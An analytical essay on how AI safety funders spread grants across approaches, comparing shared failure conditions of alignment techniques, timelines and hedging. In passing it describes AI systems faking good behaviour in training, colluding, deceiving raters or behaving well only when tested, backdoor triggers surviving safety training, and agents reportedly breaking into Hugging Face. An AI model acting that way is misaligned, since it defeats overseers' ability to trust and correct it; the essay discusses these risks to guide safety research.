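Berger and Oehlsen describe testing different "theories of change" (accounts of how a project would reduce the risk) and adapting to the results. They also support experts who disagree with the foundation and with one another. One group the foundation had funded found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens. Another grantee, RAND, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The two studies looked at somewhat different conditions, but a funder that had paid for only one would have been too confident in that study's answer. The foundation also ran an essay contest to challenge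 its views on AI risk, though this was closer to paying for a review than to funding a rival approach. The top prize went to a paper that argued against the foundation's views.

Much of the foundation's spread is across complementary work, rather than for learning or coverage. Berger and Oehlsen divide its AI work into finding out what AI systems can do, developing safeguards, and training people and building organisations. A test that detects a dangerous ability prevents harm only if somebody has a safeguard to apply, and tests and safeguards both need trained staff. The spending on organisations also creates option value. For example, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as reported by Stan (2026), in *AI safety's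 funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

Open Philanthropy's largest open call of 2025 for technical work, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, aimed mainly to cover a wide range of research. It offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas, and an even split would have given each about $1.9 million. But the foundation marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three others. It also admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew.

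Open Philanthropy called the programme partly an experiment, which tested how many researchers wanted funding. The result could change the size of the next call, but would not show which of the 21 areas would reduce the risk.

The foundation wanted the call to cover both AI systems about as capable as people and systems far more capable. It expected many techniques that help with the first kind to fail with the second, and thought it quite possible that no approach then under discussion would be enough for superintelligent systems. Yet entirely new approaches to superintelligence were among the three areas with a high bar. That makes sense if most such proposals are weak, but it reduces coverage of the situation in which the other approaches are most likely to fail together.

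Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new AI safety organisations, is more like a pilot. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* lists grants of up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale. Founders whose work is going well can apply for more before the first grant runs out. If a founder receives the maximum at both stages, Coefficient Giving will have spent an eleventh of the total before it decides on the rest.

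The AI Risk Mitigation Fund makes learning one of its criteria for grants. Its *Our grantmaking process* lists "information value" alongside criteria such as a project's track record and its need for more money. The fund's example is a grant to Robert Miles, who explains AI safety in online videos. The fund's team made the grant while working for an earlier fund, when other funders doubted that this kind of public communication was useful. The team paid for the videos partly to find out, counts the grant among its best, and has funded Miles ever since.

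This grant counts as exploratory because its result informed a later decision by the team. But the fund's evidence is that the videos have reached hundreds of thousands of people with accurate messages, which measures audience, not risk. The grant is also a single example of success, selected by the funder. An exploratory grant that led the team to abandon a type of project would be better evidence that the criterion works.

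The fund's voting rule limits how much it can explore. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves those whose average passes a threshold of around 2.5 to 3. If one manager gives an unusual project +5 and four others give it +1, the average is 1.8 and the project gets nothing. This rule protects against the unilateralist's curse, which matters because the fund worries about grants that speed up AI progress. But it also means the grants will vary less than the managers' opinions do.

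Two other programmes put more weight on covering many approaches. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project. By February 2026, the project had over £27 million available and had made its first grants to 60 teams' projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The funded work draws on fields including cryptography, economics and cognitive science. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. It said it wanted research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more advanced systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

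The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, planned to give away $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round. Shapira, who advises the fund on grants, summed up its philosophy as "throw everything at the problem" in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026). The fund supports efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits on training and a global off switch. It also supports work that assumes these restrictions will fail, such as finding moral ideas that might lead an uncontrollable AI to treat people well. The second kind of work is most useful if the first fails, so funding both is a better hedge than funding two research programmes that rely on the same assumption.

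### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Whether 21 research areas or 60 projects give a funder many chances of success depends on how often they would fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to find out for seven techniques:

- **Human feedback** trains an AI system on people's ratings of its answers.
- **AI feedback** replaces some or all of those people with another AI system that follows written principles.
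- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable system, in the hope that the system will learn to do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds the patterns inside a system that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person divide hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined work.
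- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

Dung and Mai then judged which techniques were threatened by each of seven conditions that might defeat a technique. They relied on published research and their own reasoning, and ran no experiments. The table shows their verdicts, except for three they considered unclear.

| Condition | Techniques it threatens |
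|---|---|
| Developers refuse to accept the technique's costs | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
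| Narrow training on bad examples makes a system behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, the three techniques that fit most easily into current methods, share five of the seven weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six.

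Suppose, for illustration, that each failure condition has an independent 20% chance of holding, and that a technique works unless one of its conditions holds. Human feedback then has a 33% chance of working, and the other two techniques have 26% each. If the three techniques were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 63%. But every condition that defeats human feedback also defeats the other two, so a funder who backs all three still has a 33% chance of success, the same as one who backs only human feedback.

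Other combinations do better on these figures. Representation engineering alone has a 64% chance, and adding debate raises it to 71%, because only one problem, good behaviour failing to carry over, threatens both. Dung and Mai found this pair promising, although nobody knows whether the two techniques can work together or whether debate works in practice.

Scientist AI shares no weakness with representation engineering. If it could fail only because developers reject its weaker performance or because AI gains extreme abilities, it also has a 64% chance of working, and the chance that at least one of the two works is 87%. That figure is too optimistic, because Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to accept a system that performs much worse than their competitors'. If there is an 80% chance that developers refuse to use it, Scientist AI's chance of working falls to 16%, and the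 chance that at least one of the two works falls to 70%. Dung and Mai suggest that a publicly funded project might be more willing to accept the weaker performance, and that political action to make developers accept it would be valuable.

The calculation exaggerates because it assumes that a technique is certain to fail under any condition that threatens it, whereas Dung and Mai count a condition as a threat if it gives the technique a non-negligible chance of failing. Some of their verdicts are also debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification in their table as not threatened by faked good behaviour or collusion, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring, safety tests and regulation, which they expect to fail in different ways.

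The worry has some experimental support. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave language models a hidden trigger that made them misbehave. Training on human feedback, on examples of good behaviour, and against deliberate attacks did not remove the trigger, even in combination.

So some of the most popular approaches do not provide independent chances of success. Funding a second approach can still be worthwhile when the overlap is only partial, as it was for approaches A and B, but a funder has to compare how the two might fail. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique often deserves priority over a more reliable one if its weaknesses are different.

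An advantage of shared weaknesses is that a funder can learn about several techniques at once by funding research on them. If good behaviour in training turned out to carry over, human feedback's chance of success would rise from 33% to 41%, and the chances of five other techniques would rise too. If it turned out not to, Scientist AI would be the only one of the seven left. Few pilots of a single technique could redirect as much money. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call includes several areas of this kind of research, such as experiments on when AI systems fake good behaviour. A funder should not count these studies as extra chances of a solution, but they may be the best exploratory grants in the programme.

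### More money and the case for unusual approaches

In September 2026, Alexander Berger told the news site Semafor that wealth from AI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covered all causes, not just AI safety, and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

Some effective altruists think that, with such sums available, funders should worry more about missing good projects that don't fit the usual criteria than about wasting money on bad ones, which was the main danger when money was scarce. They argue that with little time left and no reliable model of how AI will develop, funders should make many bets that have as little in common as possible, including on people whose assumptions and methods are hard for funders to assess.

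Diminishing returns are a reason to fund unusual approaches, because once a funder's favourite has all the money it can use well, the funder gives up very little by supporting another. But neither more money nor unusualness makes approaches less likely to fail together. A new theory of how to make AI systems care about people may come from outside the field and still fail because good behaviour doesn't carry over from training, or because no developer will pay for it. A better test, based on Dung and Mai's approach, is to ask which of the conditions that threaten the favourite an unusual project would survive.

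Speed limits on AI training do well on that test. They would make sudden jumps in ability less likely, which would help four of the seven techniques, and they might succeed even if every technique failed. Their main weakness is political, and laboratory research mostly does not share it.

Other resources are still scarce. Berger and Oehlsen describe a severe shortage of trained people and established institutions, and contrast AI safety with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers. A good researcher who joins an unusual project is not available to the funder's favourite one, however rich the funder is. Assessing grants also takes time, and Coefficient Giving warned that it would not be able to reply to every application to Project Tailwind. A funder who can't tell good results from bad ones in an unfamiliar field may gain coverage from a grant there, but won't learn much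 from it.

### Whether results can arrive in time

Forecasts of when AI will match or exceed people differ by more than a decade. Berger and Oehlsen cite a median of June 2033 from users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported medians of 2050 from experts and 2047 from people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's medians are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100 and use a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

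Recent trends look faster. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, a sixfold to eightfold increase each year. Nobody knows how long such a trend will last, or at what task length AI systems would become dangerous.

The table shows how the forecast affects a funder's chance of getting an answer in time. The assumption is that advanced AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. The time needed includes time to run the project, judge the result and expand whatever worked.

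| Median forecast | Project needs 1 year | Project needs 3 years | Project needs 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years away | 71% | 35% | 0.6% |
| 7 years away | 91% | 74% | 23% |
| 24 years away | 97% | 92% | 65% |

Projects that need one or three years exceed the 20% threshold that the earlier pilot had to meet, even under the shortest forecast. A 15-year programme falls far below that threshold under the shortest forecast and barely exceeds it under the middle one. Short forecasts are therefore a strong objection to slow research but a weak one to quick pilots.

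This matters most for basic theory. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to produce usable techniques. It still wanted to fund some because it doubted that existing methods would work on systems far more capable than people. The approaches with the best chance of working on such systems may therefore be the least likely to be ready.

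A funder can respond by moving faster. In 2026, Coefficient Giving said it was planning specifically for short timelines. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute, founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, where leading mathematicians would work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation about the institute. That left little time for outside reviews like those of MIRI's work, so Coefficient Giving has to learn more from the institute's work and less from examining the proposal. The word "initial" suggests it will have a chance to use what it learns. The institute hopes to have 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 that September, so its first results may well come after many of them have been hired.

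Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because safety knowledge is worth more when it comes early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. In the baseline case, which follows an example from the AI Futures Project, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The company initially gives safety 5% of its computing power, and the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75%. Shifting more computing power away from customers, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51%.

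Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share for safety before knowing how well safety research works loses little in most of the cases tested. The exception is when safety research also makes AI more capable. This suggests that a funder should not wait for pilots before setting total safety spending. It offers little guidance on how to divide that total between approaches, because the model treats safety research as a single activity. The percentages follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts.

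### Planning for the worlds where effort matters

Planning only for the most likely date can be a mistake when funders are unsure about timing. If a funder gives equal weight to the shortest and longest forecasts in the table, a 15-year programme has a 33% chance of finishing in time, with almost all of that chance coming from the longer forecast. The funder might reasonably support the programme even while thinking it will probably be too late.

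*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, an essay by a former MIRI employee, applies this reasoning to personal decisions. The essayist's best guess is that an AI race will end in disaster and that one person can do little about it, but the essay recommends acting for the minority of outcomes in which an action can do some good. For instance, the essayist and a spouse sold their OpenAI shares in 2025 because they reasoned that if they are alive to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares will probably have become worthless by then.

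A funder can apply the same idea through an ordinary expected value calculation, in which worlds where nothing helps contribute zero, however likely they are. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 70% chance that advanced AI arrives soon and a 30% chance that it arrives late. An emergency project would cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points if AI arrives soon, and a slow research programme would cut it by 0.2 points if AI arrives late. Neither helps in the other case. The expected reduction is 0.035 points for the emergency project and 0.06 points for the slow programme, so the funder should choose the slow programme even though it will probably not help.

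The result can easily reverse. If the emergency project would cut the risk by 0.1 points, it is worth 0.07 and is the better choice. Coefficient Giving's focus on short timelines is reasonable if few other people are preparing for them. The choice depends on how much difference the money makes in each world, which need not be greatest in the world that looks safest.

This way of planning is easy to abuse. A researcher might assume that AI progress will slow down, that governments will cooperate, and that developers will pay for safety. Each assumption may make the plan look better, but five independent assumptions with a 50% chance each leave only a 3% chance that the plan will be relevant. A funder also needs to separate plans that make survival more likely from plans that are useful only if people survive. The essay makes this distinction and is mainly about the second kind. Selling shares,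 or planting avocado trees as the essayist also did, makes life more pleasant if people survive but doesn't make survival more likely.

The sale of shares is also relevant to foundations. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that large AI safety funders, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, depend heavily on the value of AI investments. Chen also asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person consulted thought the chance was probably above 10%.

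If so, they will be richest if AI advances quickly, when there is least time to explore, and poorest if it stalls, when a 15-year programme has its best chance of finishing. Another person Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter, because money would be worth much less after a crash. That is true if the danger disappears with the crash. But if the crash only postpones the danger, slow research becomes more valuable just when its funders can least afford it. A foundation that wants to hedge against long timelines could keep some of its wealth outside AI, or pay for long research programmes in advance.

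### What tests on today's models can show

Even a result that arrives in time may mislead, because researchers can test techniques only on the AI systems they have. Open Philanthropy explained in its 2025 call that success might not last because most current techniques rely on the AI being unable to outwit the people overseeing it. A more capable system might deceive the people who rate its answers, or recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dung and Mai add that no one has shown that AI feedback works when the AI giving the ratings is much less capable than the one being trained.

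A test on today's models may have a high false positive rate. Suppose that 90% of sound ideas pass the test, but so do 75% of ideas that will fail on stronger systems. If approach B passes, its chance of working rises from 8% to about 9.4%, still below approach A's 10%. The funder would back A whatever the result, so testing B is worthless.

Testing A is more useful. If the same pass rates apply, A has a 28% chance of failing the test, and a failure would reduce its chance of working from 10% to 3.6%. The funder would then switch to B, which has an 8% chance, so the test raises the overall chance of success from 10% to 11.2%. When almost everything passes, a funder learns most from trying to break the approach it favours, because only a failure would change its estimate much. The eight areas that Open Philanthropy favoured in 2025 included several attempts of this kind, such as searching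 for inputs that make a system misbehave and planting hidden triggers to see whether standard training removes them.

Repeating the same test on each new generation of models would also help. A technique that works equally well on three successive generations is more likely to work on the fourth than one whose performance is declining, although either could still fail suddenly. The test has to be repeated often. The 2025 call expected projects to last between six months and two years. If task lengths keep doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, the newest systems at the end of a two-year project will complete tasks 40 to 64 times as long as the newest systems could at the start.

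AI systems that can do research could make pilots much cheaper. If a pilot cost 1% of the budget instead of 5%, it would be worthwhile with only a 4% chance of arriving in time, instead of 20%, and a funder could test many more approaches at once. But lower costs do not make an inaccurate test useful, and automated research could raise the rate of false positives. An AI system that is good at producing convincing results may produce convincing wrong ones, and people will struggle to catch the errors if judging the work is nearly as hard as doing it. That difficulty is also one of the conditions that threaten four of the seven techniques, so a funder who relied on AI researchers to choose between those techniques could be misled in the same circumstances in which the techniques would fail. Automated research is safest to rely on when people can easily check the result, for example when an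 AI system claims to have found an input that defeats a safeguard and anyone can try it.
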